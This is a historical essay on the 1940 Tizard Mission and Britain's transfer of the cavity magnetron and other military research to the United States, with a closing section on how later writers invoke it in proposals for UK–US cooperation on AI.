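# The 1940 Tizard Mission as a precedent for UK–US cooperation on AI

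## Why Britain gave its radar secrets to the United States in 1940

The Tizard Mission, officially the British Technical and Scientific Mission, was a delegation of seven people that went to the United States and Canada in the autumn of 1940 to hand over British military research. Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser, proposed and led it. The most important item it carried was a cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that produces powerful radio waves about 10 centimetres long and so made compact, precise radar possible. The United States was still neutral and had promised nothing specific in return. The gift led American scientists to build a large radar laboratory, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the mission as a model for what Britain might offer the United States in exchange for a share of American AI research and computing power. The mission's value as a model depends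 on what Britain had in 1940, what it lacked, and why its government gave its research away when it might have traded it.

### Research without factories

The defeat of France in June 1940 took away Britain's main ally. On 30 June the British government instructed Lord Lothian, its ambassador in Washington, to tell the Americans that Britain must look to them for aircraft, munitions and raw materials "on an altogether larger scale than hitherto". The wording is in a note to *Mr S. M. Bruce, High Commissioner in London*, a published Australian cable. The web history *World War II British scientific establishment* describes Britain as fast going bankrupt, with advanced military technology the one attractive thing its new prime minister, Winston Churchill, had to offer.

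Radar was the best of the secrets Britain had to offer. Tizard had chaired the Air Ministry's committee on the scientific survey of air defence since January 1935, and the committee had backed radar when it was little more than a calculation on paper. According to *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026), by the outbreak of war in September 1939 Britain had twenty working stations on its coasts, at a cost of about ten million pounds, and a system for directing fighters from what the stations detected.

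Britain was short of the industrial capacity to make the next generation of equipment in quantity. *The Tizard Mission* (2015), a history by Washington's public broadcaster WETA, gives this shortage as a reason for the mission, and production figures support this. According to Redhead (2001), in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*, the two British companies that manufactured the magnetron had made about 2,000 by the end of 1941, well over a year after they had a working design. The United States had spare industrial capacity, but its public and Congress largely wanted to stay out of the war.

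### Why ten centimetres mattered

Radar works by timing echoes. A transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves, an aircraft or ship reflects a little of it, and a receiver picks up the reflection. Radio waves travel at 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second has come from an object 150 kilometres away. The coastal stations, known as Chain Home, used waves 10 to 13 metres long. Redhead gives their range as about 150 miles against aircraft at 15,000 feet, while Cortes puts the dependable range at sixty to seventy miles.

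Waves of that length need tall masts. For aircraft, British engineers had got the wavelength down to 1.5 metres, but at that wavelength an antenna small enough for an aircraft could not produce a narrow beam, however much they refined the design. The width of a radar beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a 10-degree beam needs an antenna seven wavelengths across. At 1.5 metres, that is about 10.5 metres, nearly the wingspan of a Spitfire. At 10 centimetres, it is 0.7 metres, which fits in an aircraft's nose.

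A night fighter with a small antenna and a radar set working at a wavelength of 1.5 metres sent each pulse in all directions, much of it downwards. The ground returned a strong echo that swamped the faint one from any aircraft farther away than the ground. A fighter flying at 3,000 metres could therefore hope to find a bomber only within about 3 kilometres. A narrow forward beam avoids this problem, and it also gives a sharper picture and smaller equipment.

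Nobody in Britain had a transmitter for radar at centimetre wavelengths. Ordinary valves (the British word for vacuum tubes) lost power quickly below 1.5 metres. Mark Oliphant, who ran the physics department at Birmingham University, pressed for a tube that would give about 1 kilowatt at 10 centimetres, and his group began work on one under an Admiralty contract. John Randall and Henry Boot developed a magnetron while most of the group worked on a different device. Boot later recalled that the two ended up together because neither was doing much at the time. They settled the basic design in one afternoon's discussion in November 1939. Their first tube, with sealing wax round its joints, ran on 21 February 1940 and gave about 400 watts of continuous power at 9.8 centimetres.

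### How the cavity magnetron works

The cathode, a heated rod that gives off electrons, stands at the centre of the tube. The anode, a thick copper block held at a high positive voltage relative to the rod, surrounds it. Randall and Boot drilled six round holes, called cavities, through the block, and each opens onto the central space through a narrow slot. The voltage pulls electrons outwards from the rod, but a magnetic field parallel to the rod bends their paths sideways, so they circle the rod in a cloud instead of flying straight to the copper.

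Each cavity has a natural frequency set by its dimensions, much as a bottle hums at a certain pitch when somebody blows across its neck. For these cavities it was about three thousand million cycles a second, the frequency of a 10-centimetre wave. Electrons sweeping past the slots set the cavities oscillating, which puts an electric field across each slot that reverses every half-cycle. An electron that reaches a slot while the field opposes it slows down and gives up energy to the cavity. It then drifts outwards, losing more energy at each slot it passes, until it lands on the copper. An electron that arrives while the field is pushing it along takes energy from the cavity, but its path curves back towards the rod, where it can take little more. The electrons that give energy to the cavities therefore keep moving past the slots for much longer than those that take it. A loop of wire in one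 of the cavities carries the power out.

For this to happen, the cloud must move round by one segment of the copper in half a cycle. Eric Megaw, the valve specialist at the General Electric Company (GEC) in Wembley, a British firm separate from the American General Electric, set out this condition in a 1946 paper, which Ciardiello reprints in *The Development of the British Cavity Magnetron*. With eight cavities, the cloud must make an eighth of a turn in about a sixth of a nanosecond, or some 750 million turns a second. The designer sets this speed by choosing the voltage and magnet, because the electrons travel round the rod at a speed equal to the electric field divided by the magnetic field.

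Megaw saw the Birmingham tube in April 1940, when it still needed a large electromagnet and a vacuum pump running beside it. He closed the ends of the block with metal discs, which let the magnet's poles sit much closer together, and cooled it with air instead of water. GEC's sealed version of the Birmingham design used a 50-pound magnet, while Megaw's redesign for aircraft used a 6-pound one, according to slides from a University of Edinburgh lecture (2024). He also ran the tube in short bursts at very high voltage. In his tests it fired fifty pulses a second, each lasting 30 millionths of a second. Because the pulses were so short, the average power was only 15 watts, but radar depends on the power during the pulse, which was 10 kilowatts.

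Bursts of that strength required a cathode that could release many electrons at once. Henri Gutton in Paris had built a magnetron with such a cathode, which was large and coated in oxide. Most specialists had expected it to fail under the bombardment inside the tube. His colleague Maurice Ponte brought samples to Wembley on 8 May 1940, two days before Germany attacked in the west. Megaw put an oxide cathode into his second tube, which first ran at the end of June, and within a fortnight he had measured about 10 kilowatts. Demand for samples was so urgent that GEC's workshop used the chamber of a Colt revolver, which was the right size, as a guide for drilling the six holes. In early August Megaw had an eight-cavity version that reached the same power with the small magnet. In September researchers at Swanage, on the Dorset coast, detected a surfaced submarine with a set on the shore.

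Engineers outside Britain had also worked on the cavity magnetron. A. L. Samuel of Bell Telephone Laboratories in the United States had filed a patent on a four-cavity tube in 1934. Two Soviet engineers, Aleksereff and Malearoff, got 300 watts at 10 centimetres in 1936–37, and the Japan Radio Company had an eight-cavity tube giving 500 watts by 1939. IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019) adds France to the list and remarks that none of these countries pursued the development. Ciardiello argues that Randall and Boot's tube might have remained a laboratory curiosity without Megaw. In the summer of 1940, Britain therefore had a light, sealed tube that a factory could copy. Its lead over anyone who took the idea up again was of uncertain length, so the secret would lose value while Britain waited.

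### The argument about asking for something in return

British and French scientists had already shared their expertise with American colleagues between 1917 and 1919, according to a review of *Top Secret Exchange* (Zimmerman, 1996), the standard history of the mission. The book also describes failed British attempts to revive this cooperation in the late 1930s. Early in 1940 Tizard proposed trying again, and the physiologist A. V. Hill, a Nobel laureate who had sat on Tizard's air defence committee since it began, went to Washington to explore the possibility.

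Hill was instructed to trade secrets, but he found that he could not sensibly do so because, as Physiology News points out, he could not know what Britain would get in return. To agree on a trade, each side would have had to describe what it held, and a good description of a secret device gives much of the secret away. Hill came to believe that Britain should tell the Americans everything and hope that they would do the same. Experience at the embassy supported this view. In June, its air attaché's office was lobbying senators and congressmen for the American bomb sight, arguing that Britain now had one just as good, but the Americans kept refusing to share it.

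Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* records that both Churchill and Robert Watson-Watt, who had led the building of the first British radar, opposed giving the secrets to the United States. Brittain reports in a 1985 Physics Today article that one reason for hesitation was fear that the magnetron's design would pass from the Americans to German intelligence. American officers, for their part, thought Britain might fall within months and that Germany would then obtain whatever they had told the British.

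Accounts of Churchill's role conflict. Bowen, the mission's radar specialist, wrote in his memoir *Radar Days* (1987) that Churchill as prime minister strongly supported Tizard's proposal and spoke directly to President Roosevelt about it; the student web project *The Tizard Mission* reproduces the passage. Zimmerman finds Churchill's part "remarkably inconsistent", and Oliver (1996), reviewing Zimmerman's *Top Secret Exchange*, says the book portrays Churchill as an outspoken sceptic. Zimmerman is more reliable here, because Bowen was a young physicist who took no part in these discussions and published his account 47 years later. Churchill did consider the subject early. On 21 May, eleven days after taking office, he wrote to the First Lord of the Admiralty about technical exchange with the United States (Churchill Archives Centre, 1940). Final approval came only on 9 August, and Redhead,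 who follows Zimmerman, calls the manoeuvres in between extraordinarily short-sighted.

Tizard argued for giving the secrets away without conditions because Britain wanted American factories and laboratories to work on its devices, which they could not start doing until Britain shared the designs. Bargaining would delay production while Britain was under attack. A leak was a real risk, but a magnetron that Britain could not build in quantity did little for its defence. The argument became easier to accept as the summer went on, and in July Lothian wrote to Roosevelt offering full details of British equipment and asking the Americans to reciprocate.

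Britain expected something in return and said so, but it gave up the right to fix the terms beforehand or to hold anything back until the United States had reciprocated. Unlike the technical exchange, that summer's deal over destroyers specified what each side would give, with Britain providing bases in Bermuda and elsewhere in return for fifty old American ships. The US State Department's *United Kingdom* volume of diplomatic papers for 1940 files the two matters under separate headings.

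### The members and the black box

Tizard flew out on 14 August with Group Captain F. L. Pearce of the Royal Air Force. They stopped first in Ottawa, where Tizard began to arrange Canada's part, and reached Washington on 22 August. The other five sailed from Liverpool at the end of the month:

- Brigadier F. C. Wallace, for the army
- Captain Faulkner, for the navy
- John Cockcroft, a nuclear physicist working on army research
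- E. G. Bowen, for radar
- A. E. Woodward-Nutt of the Air Ministry, as secretary

Bowen had been in the original radar team. The Australian Academy of Science's biographical memoir *Edward George Bowen 1911-1991* repeats his claim that the team first detected an aircraft, a flying boat 17 miles away, on 17 June 1935. The mission's ship, the *Duchess of Richmond*, was also taking more than a thousand sailors to man the destroyers Britain had just obtained.

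They brought a black metal solicitor's deed box full of manuals, circuit diagrams, blueprints and films. According to Redhead, the box also held the magnetron, GEC's type E1189, serial number 12. The papers covered much besides radar, including rockets, gunsights, submarine detection, self-sealing fuel tanks, plastic explosive, a fuse that set off a shell when it came near its target, and Frank Whittle's jet engine. They did not include the report of the MAUD Committee, the British body that judged an atomic bomb feasible, though popular lists often add it. The committee did not finish that report until July 1941. However, the memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls that prompted the committee's work dates from early 1940, and the mission did raise the atomic question with American physicists.

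### The September meetings

The main American partner was the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which Roosevelt had created in June 1940 under the engineer Vannevar Bush to direct civilian research for the military. Alfred Loomis chaired its section for short-wave radar, the Microwave Committee. He was a rich and technically able Wall Street financier who had kept a private physics laboratory at Tuxedo Park, north of New York. Shapin's *Talking with Alfred* stresses that he was extremely close to his older cousin Henry Stimson. Stimson was by then Secretary of War, so a discovery that impressed Loomis would reach the cabinet quickly.

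Formal talks opened on 10 September, and both sides were cautious at first. Bowen remembered that in the first weeks the British hinted at the magnetron without describing it. The British did describe Chain Home, and they learned that the US Navy had its own long-wave pulse radar. The Navy showed its equipment at its research laboratory in Anacostia. In a statement reproduced by the Naval Historical Society of Australia, Tizard later said that radar had been "invented" in America at about the same time as in England, but that the Americans were far behind in using it. Bournemouth University notes that American equipment was more advanced in some respects.

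The Americans were stuck on short-wavelength radar. Loomis and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, had surveyed American microwave research earlier in the year. Bell and General Electric had done good work on receivers, and the Navy had an experimental 10-centimetre radar, but it lacked transmitter power and nobody knew how to get more. On 19 September, after hearing this, Cockcroft and Bowen showed the magnetron to Loomis, Compton, an American admiral and the NDRC's Carroll Wilson. Bowen wrote that its output of 10 kilowatts at 10 centimetres shook those present.

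Accounts differ on where the British first showed the Americans the magnetron. Redhead says it was Loomis's apartment in Washington, and WETA says it was the Wardman Park Hotel, which may be the same address, since the hotel let apartments. American Scientist's *Tuxedo Park*, a review of Jennet Conant's biography of Loomis, opens with the two British physicists taking the tube out of a small wooden box in a mansion in Tuxedo Park on the evening of 29 September. The tube was said to have 1,000 times the power of any comparable transmitter known to American technicians. Bowen's memoir reconciles the Washington and Tuxedo Park accounts. He writes that they produced the magnetron "once again" at Tuxedo Park, this time with drawings and construction details. The Americans therefore learned of the tube in Washington and received the means to copy it at Tuxedo Park ten days later. Redhead does not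 list Tizard among those present at Tuxedo Park. Tizard had concluded that money was still an obstacle to obtaining large American resources, and in the days before that weekend he was settling the production of radar sets in Canada, first in Ottawa and then, on 27 September, in Washington with C. D. Howe, the Canadian munitions minister.

None of the earlier tubes had given the Navy the power it needed, and those who had spent 1940 on the problem had no doubt that the British tube was important. After hearing from Loomis, Stimson wrote in his diary that the Americans were getting "infinitely more from the British than we could give them", and a start two years ahead of where they had been. A reviewer of Conant's book in Physics Today thought the excitement a little naive, and called the tube an improvement on a forgotten American magnetron of 1934. The reviewer has a point about who came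 first.

At Tuxedo Park the Microwave Committee had agreed that Bell would copy the tube if it performed as the British said. On 6 October Bowen connected it at Bell's laboratory in Whippany, New Jersey. It had not run for two months, but it immediately produced 10 to 15 kilowatts. Bell's engineers then X-rayed it and found eight cavities where the British drawings showed six. Ciardiello shows from GEC's records that the change was deliberate. Megaw had recalculated the design for eight cavities so that it would work with the small magnet, and officials approved the result on 6 August, the day before Bowen chose his sample, so the drawings in the safe were a day out of date. Bowen's account, which Redhead and many others follow, makes the tube sound like an oddity. In his telling, a suspicious Bell summoned him back to explain, and a puzzled Megaw eventually recalled by telephone that the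 first ten tubes in his batch of twelve had six cavities, the eleventh seven and the twelfth eight. Bell copied the tube rather than the drawings, and by 2 December had delivered the first five copies to the new Radiation Laboratory at MIT.

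## What the exchange produced and what Britain got back, 1940 to 1958

### From one tube to a million

The five magnetrons that Bell delivered to MIT were part of an order for thirty that the NDRC placed after the test at Whippany. *The Magnetron as a Generator of Centimeter Waves* (1946), by the Bell engineers Fisk, Hagstrum and Hartman, dates the first working copies to mid-November 1940. That date fits the deliveries better than the claim, common in popular accounts, that Bell finished all thirty by the end of October.

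Bell also wanted the tube for its own work. In the summer of 1940 it was finishing a radar for directing naval guns, which operated at a wavelength of about 43 centimetres. To get 2 kilowatts per pulse from the transmitter's two valves, the engineers had to drive them so hard that they soon wore out. The British tube gave several times that power at four times the frequency. Making it four times larger for the longer wavelength would have required an enormous magnet, so Bell's engineers shortened the copper block and went back to six cavities. The US Navy used the resulting radar in several important battles. By 1945 Bell had developed fifteen families of magnetron, for wavelengths from 1 to 45 centimetres.

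Redhead puts total wartime production at well over a million tubes, from at least six American companies and Northern Electric in Montreal. In Britain, the two main manufacturers had made 2,000 by the end of 1941, and a workshop at Birmingham University made about 1,000 between 1941 and 1943. These figures cover different periods, so they can't be compared exactly, but they support Tizard's judgement about where mass production had to happen.

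British research continued to improve the American tubes after the first sample. A magnetron with eight cavities can oscillate in several patterns, each at a slightly different frequency, and early tubes tended to slip from one pattern to another. In September 1941 the Birmingham group used a method devised by John Sayers to make tubes in which metal straps joined alternate segments of the copper. The straps moved the frequencies of the unwanted patterns further from that of the wanted one, and in one comparison efficiency rose from 12 to 55 per cent. Oliphant, who was in the United States at the time, passed the method on. Fisk and colleagues say that a continuous exchange of visits and written reports between the two countries' laboratories greatly accelerated the work.

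### The Radiation Laboratory

After seeing the magnetron, Loomis's Microwave Committee concluded that it needed a central laboratory staffed by research physicists. The NDRC had no power to run a laboratory, but it could pay an existing institution to do so. On 17 October 1940 Compton agreed to host the laboratory at MIT, and eight days later the NDRC approved a contract with initial funding of $455,000. The organisers chose the name "Radiation Laboratory" to suggest nuclear physics and hide the work on radar. Civilian scientists ran the laboratory and did not report directly to the military. This was roughly the British arrangement, as a National Academies history points out.

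The MIT Radiation Laboratory's first three projects, all prompted by Britain's experience of air attack, were a 10-centimetre radar for night fighters, a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system. The director, Lee DuBridge, and most of his recruits were physicists who knew high-frequency equipment from particle accelerators but had never built a radar. On 4 January 1941 their first set, on an MIT roof, picked up echoes from buildings across the Charles River. It used one antenna to transmit and another to receive, which was impossible in an aircraft. To use one antenna for both, they needed a switch that would protect the receiver from the outgoing pulse and then let in the echo a few millionths of a second later. They had a working switch within a week.

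The laboratory had about 30 physicists in mid-December 1940, about 500 staff a year later, and more than 1,000 at the end of 1942. Henry Guerlac, its official historian, counted 3,897 employees in August 1945. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later radar laboratory at the same university, gives a lower peak of 3,500, with spending close to $4 million a month.

Much of this growth came after the United States entered the war. DuBridge had half expected the laboratory to close in 1942. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, he sold his house in Rochester and moved to Boston for good.

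MIT News credits the laboratory with more than 100 radar systems. Equipment of the laboratory's design accounted for about $1.35 billion, nearly half of what the United States spent on radar, and industrial contractors built most of the sets. MIT News is therefore too broad in crediting the laboratory with almost half of the radar used in the war and with the construction of $1.5 billion worth of equipment.

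### Two of its radars in use

The SCR-720, an airborne radar for night fighters, began with a scanning method that British engineers had set aside. To search the sky ahead of the aircraft with a narrow beam, they had considered spinning the dish about a vertical axis while tilting it up and down, so that the beam swept in horizontal stripes. They could not quickly find a way to feed power into a spinning antenna, so they chose a simpler arrangement with a fixed antenna and a wobbling dish. The Radiation Laboratory pursued the spinning dish and solved the problem. By coincidence, the British and American sets both first flew on 10 March 1941.

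Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who had led Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain, saw the American set that April and pressed for its development. The laboratory's partners sent one to England in the summer, installed in a Canadian airliner. It performed well but was too large and used too much power for the RAF's Beaufighter, and Britain cancelled its order. Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm, then redesigned the set and cut its weight from about 600 pounds to 412.

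The RAF changed its mind because of "window", strips of metallised paper that bombers dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. British bomber commanders wanted to use it over Germany, but tests in September 1942 showed that it would make Britain's own night-fighter radar almost useless if Germany copied it. The SCR-720 worked better against window. Once the RAF had decided to adopt the SCR-720, Britain released window for use in 1943. Production sets arrived that December and reached front-line squadrons early in 1944, just as German bombers began dropping window over England. The RAF kept using the radar into the 1950s.

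The SCR-584 radar aimed anti-aircraft guns and could follow an aircraft without an operator steering it. Its beam spun at a slight angle around the dish's axis, so the echo from a target off the axis grew and faded with each turn. The timing showed which way the dish had to move, and motors moved it until the echo was steady. An electrical computer from Bell calculated where the aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In trials in February 1942, the prototype's typical errors were under a sixteenth of a degree in direction and about twenty yards in range. On 2 April the US Army ordered 1,256 sets, and production eventually reached nearly 1,700.

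Delays kept it out of combat until February 1944, when Allied troops used it against German aircraft attacking their beachhead at Anzio in Italy. That summer, Britain used it against the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft carrying a ton of explosive. In the first week after the guns moved to the south-east coast, they destroyed 17 per cent of the V-1s that entered their zone. By the last week of August the figure was 74 per cent. The number of shells fired for each V-1 destroyed fell from 2,500 to 100.

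Radar was only one reason the defence against the V-1 succeeded. The guns had moved to a place where they could fire freely, their crews were gaining practice, and the shells carried the new proximity fuse, which exploded them close to the target. The fuse was also among the designs in Tizard's box, and American factories made it in quantities Britain could not match. The defence against the V-1 is therefore the clearest case of Britain receiving back, as finished weapons, ideas it had given away in 1940.

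### The account for Britain

Some of Britain's returns came directly from the mission, while others depended on later American decisions.

| What Britain received | From | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| American research on British radar problems | November 1940 | The mission |
| A British voice inside the Radiation Laboratory | November 1940 | The mission |
| Canadian magnetrons and gun-laying radar | February 1941 | The mission |
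| American equipment without immediate payment | March 1941 | Lend-Lease |
| Mass production of microwave radar | 1942 | American entry into the war |
| American radar specialists working in England | September 1943 | American entry into the war |

Bowen stayed on as Britain's representative at the laboratory, and his successor, Denis Robinson, showed how much such a post could achieve. Robinson arrived in July 1941 with instructions to persuade the Americans to work on radar for finding submarines, because the night bombing of Britain had eased and U-boats were sinking ships faster than Allied yards could replace them. DuBridge began to run down the original night-fighter project, and by the autumn, with the United States still neutral, the laboratory had at least five submarine-hunting projects. Britain had operational experience that the Americans lacked, though no agreement entitled it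 to set the laboratory's priorities. After Pearl Harbor, the presence of U-boats off the American coast gave DuBridge reason enough to put this work first.

The mission also changed Canada's part in the war. In 1939 the Canadian government had refused its National Research Council $105,000 for radar research, and the council's radio section had five scientists. According to Redhead, the mission's advice led to a large expansion of Research Enterprises Ltd., a factory near Toronto that the government had set up to make optical equipment. Northern Electric produced satisfactory magnetrons early in February 1941, which went into a Canadian gun-laying radar. Brigadier Wallace, the mission's army member, stayed to run the council's radio branch, which by 1945 had more staff than the rest of the council combined.

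Lend-Lease, which Congress passed in March 1941, ended the dollar shortage that had worried Tizard the previous September. Under it, the United States supplied the British Empire with about $31 billion of goods, mostly aircraft, ships, food and other things unrelated to the mission. Congress acted because Britain was running out of money and Roosevelt wanted Britain to go on fighting. The mission did not produce Lend-Lease, though it may have added to goodwill, and it meant that the United States had microwave radars to lend.

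Britain did not get the Norden bomb sight, a mechanical computer that calculated when to release a bomb. Roosevelt apologised and said that Britain could have it only if somebody showed that Germany had something similar. Germany already had drawings of the sight, which Hermann Lang, an inspector at the Norden company, had given to German agents in the late 1930s. Tizard took the refusal calmly, since he thought other American devices more useful. He asked for the sight's outside dimensions so that Britain could adapt its bombers to take it if the Americans relented. The refusal shows that the British gift did not oblige the Americans to share everything in return, even when the head of the mission asked.

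The commercial loss is harder to measure. Britain supplied the magnetron without first settling royalties or a share of later sales. American firms learned to mass-produce it, and the Radiation Laboratory's contracts gave the US government title to inventions made there. After the war the magnetron went into civilian radar and, through the American company Raytheon, into the microwave oven. In 1949 a British commission awarded Randall, Boot and Sayers £36,000 between them. Later American sales cannot all be counted as income that Britain gave up, because Britain could not have made those tubes during the war, and Samuel's 1934 patent might have given Bell grounds to contest a British claim.

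The jet engine was perhaps the larger industrial gift. The mission conveyed little about it, and Bush later recalled that Tizard did not seem to know the details. In July 1941, Bush told General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, that if British production plans were realistic, Whittle's engine was "extraordinarily advanced". Britain sent an engine in October, General Electric built its own version, and the first American jet aircraft flew a year later. General Electric eventually became one of the world's largest makers of jet engines. The mission had opened the channel for the transfer, but Britain decided separately to send the engine, when Lend-Lease was already in force.

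### Atomic research, from partnership to exclusion and back

Atomic research also began with a British lead, but it went much less smoothly. Members of the mission visited Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and told him that Frisch and Peierls had calculated that a bomb was possible. Fermi was sceptical, since his own experiments aimed at producing power from uranium. The mission members concluded that such work in the United States and Canada was probably irrelevant to the war, although they arranged some money for George Laurence's experiments in Ottawa. They therefore played only a small part in the origin of the bomb.

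British research on the atomic bomb had more influence in the United States in 1941. In December 1940 Franz Simon had reported that industry could separate the rare form of uranium a bomb needs. The MAUD Committee's findings the following summer helped persuade Bush that the United States should make a serious effort. In October 1941 Roosevelt proposed to Churchill that the two countries coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly. Britain responded coolly because it believed it was ahead and worried about American security.

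Within a year the American atomic bomb project was far larger than Britain's. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". He now favoured a merger, but the Americans had less need of one. In January 1943 they limited sharing to information that Britain could use during the war.

Churchill regained much of what Britain had lost by appealing directly to Roosevelt. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, the two leaders promised that their countries would not use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or pass information about it to third parties without each other's consent. A joint committee, with a Canadian member, would oversee the work. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain should have from atomic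 energy after the war. About two dozen scientists from the British mission, including Frisch and Peierls, then worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

Roosevelt made the agreement in secret and on his own authority. A further understanding in September 1944 promised full collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt died in April 1945, and most members of Congress knew of neither. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which banned the transfer of information on nuclear weapons to any foreign country, including Britain. The arrest that spring of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union, had strengthened the case for a strict law. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, in return for limited technical exchanges.

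Britain built its own nuclear weapons, drawing on what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored the exchange of weapon designs and allowed Britain to buy an American submarine reactor. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had made Washington keener to pool scientific work with its allies. Britain's tests also helped it qualify for the exchange, because Congress had amended the law to allow the fullest sharing only with allies that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons.

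Radar cooperation did not break down in the same way during the war. Both countries needed working sets immediately, British forces were using them in combat, and neither government expected radar to decide the postwar balance of power. The Americans could finish the bomb without much British help and had strong reasons to keep the result to themselves.

### How historians judge the mission

James Phinney Baxter, the official historian of American wartime science, gave the most famous verdict in 1946. He called the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores" and the most important item in reverse Lend-Lease, the aid that allies gave the United States. The label is loose, since Lend-Lease did not exist in 1940. Baxter was writing the history of the organisation that had built on the British gift, which gave him no obvious reason to exaggerate the foreign contribution. *The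 magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*, a 1985 article in Physics Today, similarly credits the radars that followed with giving the Allies "a decisive technical lead".

Stephen Phelps, a writer and broadcaster, goes further in the subtitle of his book on the mission, which calls it the operation "that changed the course of World War II". The magnetron's importance alone cannot establish that claim about the whole war, because Britain would have had the magnetron without telling the Americans, and it put its own 10-centimetre radar on warships in 1941. The claim depends on what American research and production added, and on how much later those contributions would have come without the mission.

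Zimmerman also considers the mission vital to the Allied war effort, but he puts more weight on the habits of trust it created. He writes that it "stripped away any pretence of petty nationalistic security concerns" that would have impeded free exchange. Oliver admires Zimmerman's book but says this claim does not stand up to close scrutiny. The atomic record supports Oliver, because less than three years after the mission each government had held back from the other for reasons of security and national advantage. Zimmerman's argument is much more convincing for radar.

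David Edgerton argues in *Britain's War Machine* (2011) that Britain in 1940 was a rich industrial and scientific power with an empire's resources behind it, and that later writers exaggerated its weakness and isolation. The history of radar partly supports him. British engineers had a 10-centimetre magnetron giving more than a megawatt by May 1941, and they flew a night-fighter radar as early as the Americans did. If Edgerton is right, the mission looks more like a sensible division of labour than a desperate act. Even so, Britain was short of dollars and could not match American output of magnetrons.

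These writers agree on most of the events. They differ mainly over what would have happened without the exchange, for which the evidence is indirect. The United States would probably have developed microwave radar anyway. The Microwave Committee existed before Tizard arrived, its members knew that transmitter power was the obstacle, and the Soviet engineers published their cavity magnetron in 1940. Samuel was one of the five Bell specialists who met Bowen on 3 October to plan the first test.

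But Bell had held Samuel's patent for years without developing a high-power tube from it. Germany gives further reason to doubt that the Americans would have developed one quickly. It had excellent radar in 1939 and had done extensive magnetron research, yet its engineers first encountered a high-power cavity magnetron in February 1943, in a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam. They copied it very quickly. A capable country could therefore go years without the device, even though it was easy to reproduce once engineers had seen one.

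Loomis's estimate of two years gained, which Stimson recorded at the time, is therefore believable, but nobody can check it. A more cautious estimate, which assumes that Britain would have shared the tube once the United States joined the war, is that the mission brought the start forward by about fourteen months. By December 1941 the United States had used those months to build up a laboratory of some 500 people, fly airborne radars, and begin trials of a truck-mounted prototype of the SCR-584 in New Jersey.

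## The case for a UK–US AI partnership and its use of 1940, up to 2025

### Citations of the mission by name

In 2025, as in 1940, Britain was strong in research but short of the industrial means to exploit it, which makes the Tizard Mission an obvious precedent for a partnership with the United States on AI. Few people have cited it by name for that purpose. A defence company and the head of a mathematics institute did so in 2025, but neither proposed exchanging research for compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models.

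The British software firm Hadean, which supplies armed forces, sponsored an event for the mission's 85th anniversary. Its *Carrying the Tizard Spirit Forward* presents the mission as a model for alliances under strain and argues that allies do well when engineers and commanders share a purpose. The company was expanding in North America, so it had a commercial interest in this lesson. Hadean did not suggest what either country should give the other.

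Thomas Fink, a Texan physicist who directs the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, used the mission to argue for moving scientists the other way, from America to Britain. In *How Britain can borrow America's top scientists*, a June 2025 Spectator article that does not discuss AI, he urged Britain to create posts reserved for American researchers because President Trump looked set to halve the National Science Foundation's budget. He thinks visa fees are a distraction, since they and related charges made up only £30,000 of the £3 million his institute spent on its last ten foreign recruits. He calls British military technology Tizard's "currency", which suggests a trade, but Tizard had argued for handing over the secrets before agreeing what Britain would get in return.

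In his 2024 essay *People, ideas, machines VII*, Dominic Cummings also looks to wartime science for lessons that governments and AI companies could use. Cummings, who was Boris Johnson's chief adviser in Downing Street, discusses the memoir of R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Staff. Tizard appears as chairman of the air defence committee. Cummings argues that Britain's wartime successes came from rare individuals who held off normal Whitehall procedure. His argument concerns how a state organises its own science and has little bearing on what Britain should offer an ally.

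### Proposals that share the mission's logic

The more detailed proposals for sharing AI among allies do not rely on the Tizard Mission as a precedent. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, argues that the Pentagon could start with agreements it already has. Some of these let one country pay to use another's test facilities. Others can include an annex listing exactly which technical data the partners may exchange, as an American agreement with Israel did in 1970. Such an annex eases the problem A. V. Hill faced in Washington in 1940, when he could not trade secrets without knowing what the Americans had. The partners first agree on categories of information and can begin with the less sensitive ones.

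Such schemes have received little money. In 2018 the American and British defence ministries launched a joint academic programme on teams of people and machines, with up to $3 million from the United States and £1.5 million from Britain. Stanley-Lockman also identifies two obstacles that money would not remove. Allies may not want to share test results that expose weaknesses in their own systems, and private contractors often own the data that governments would like to exchange.

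The Hoover Institution essay *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the United States and close allies jointly assess what hostile states could do with the most advanced AI, and prepare countermeasures. Some of this work would mean building models designed to cause harm, to learn how to recognise and stop them. The essay, co-written by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommends starting with Britain because the two countries' AI testing institutes already work together and Britain may be further along in conducting sensitive security tests. It recommends a coalition partly because the leading companies employ people from many countries, and enough of those people must believe that the work protects more than one country.

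They compare the partnership with nuclear cooperation, including its breakdown, and expect similar arguments over which allies can join the work on AI. They treat membership of the coalition as separate from where to build data centres, so Britain could join and learn a great deal about threats without gaining any compute.

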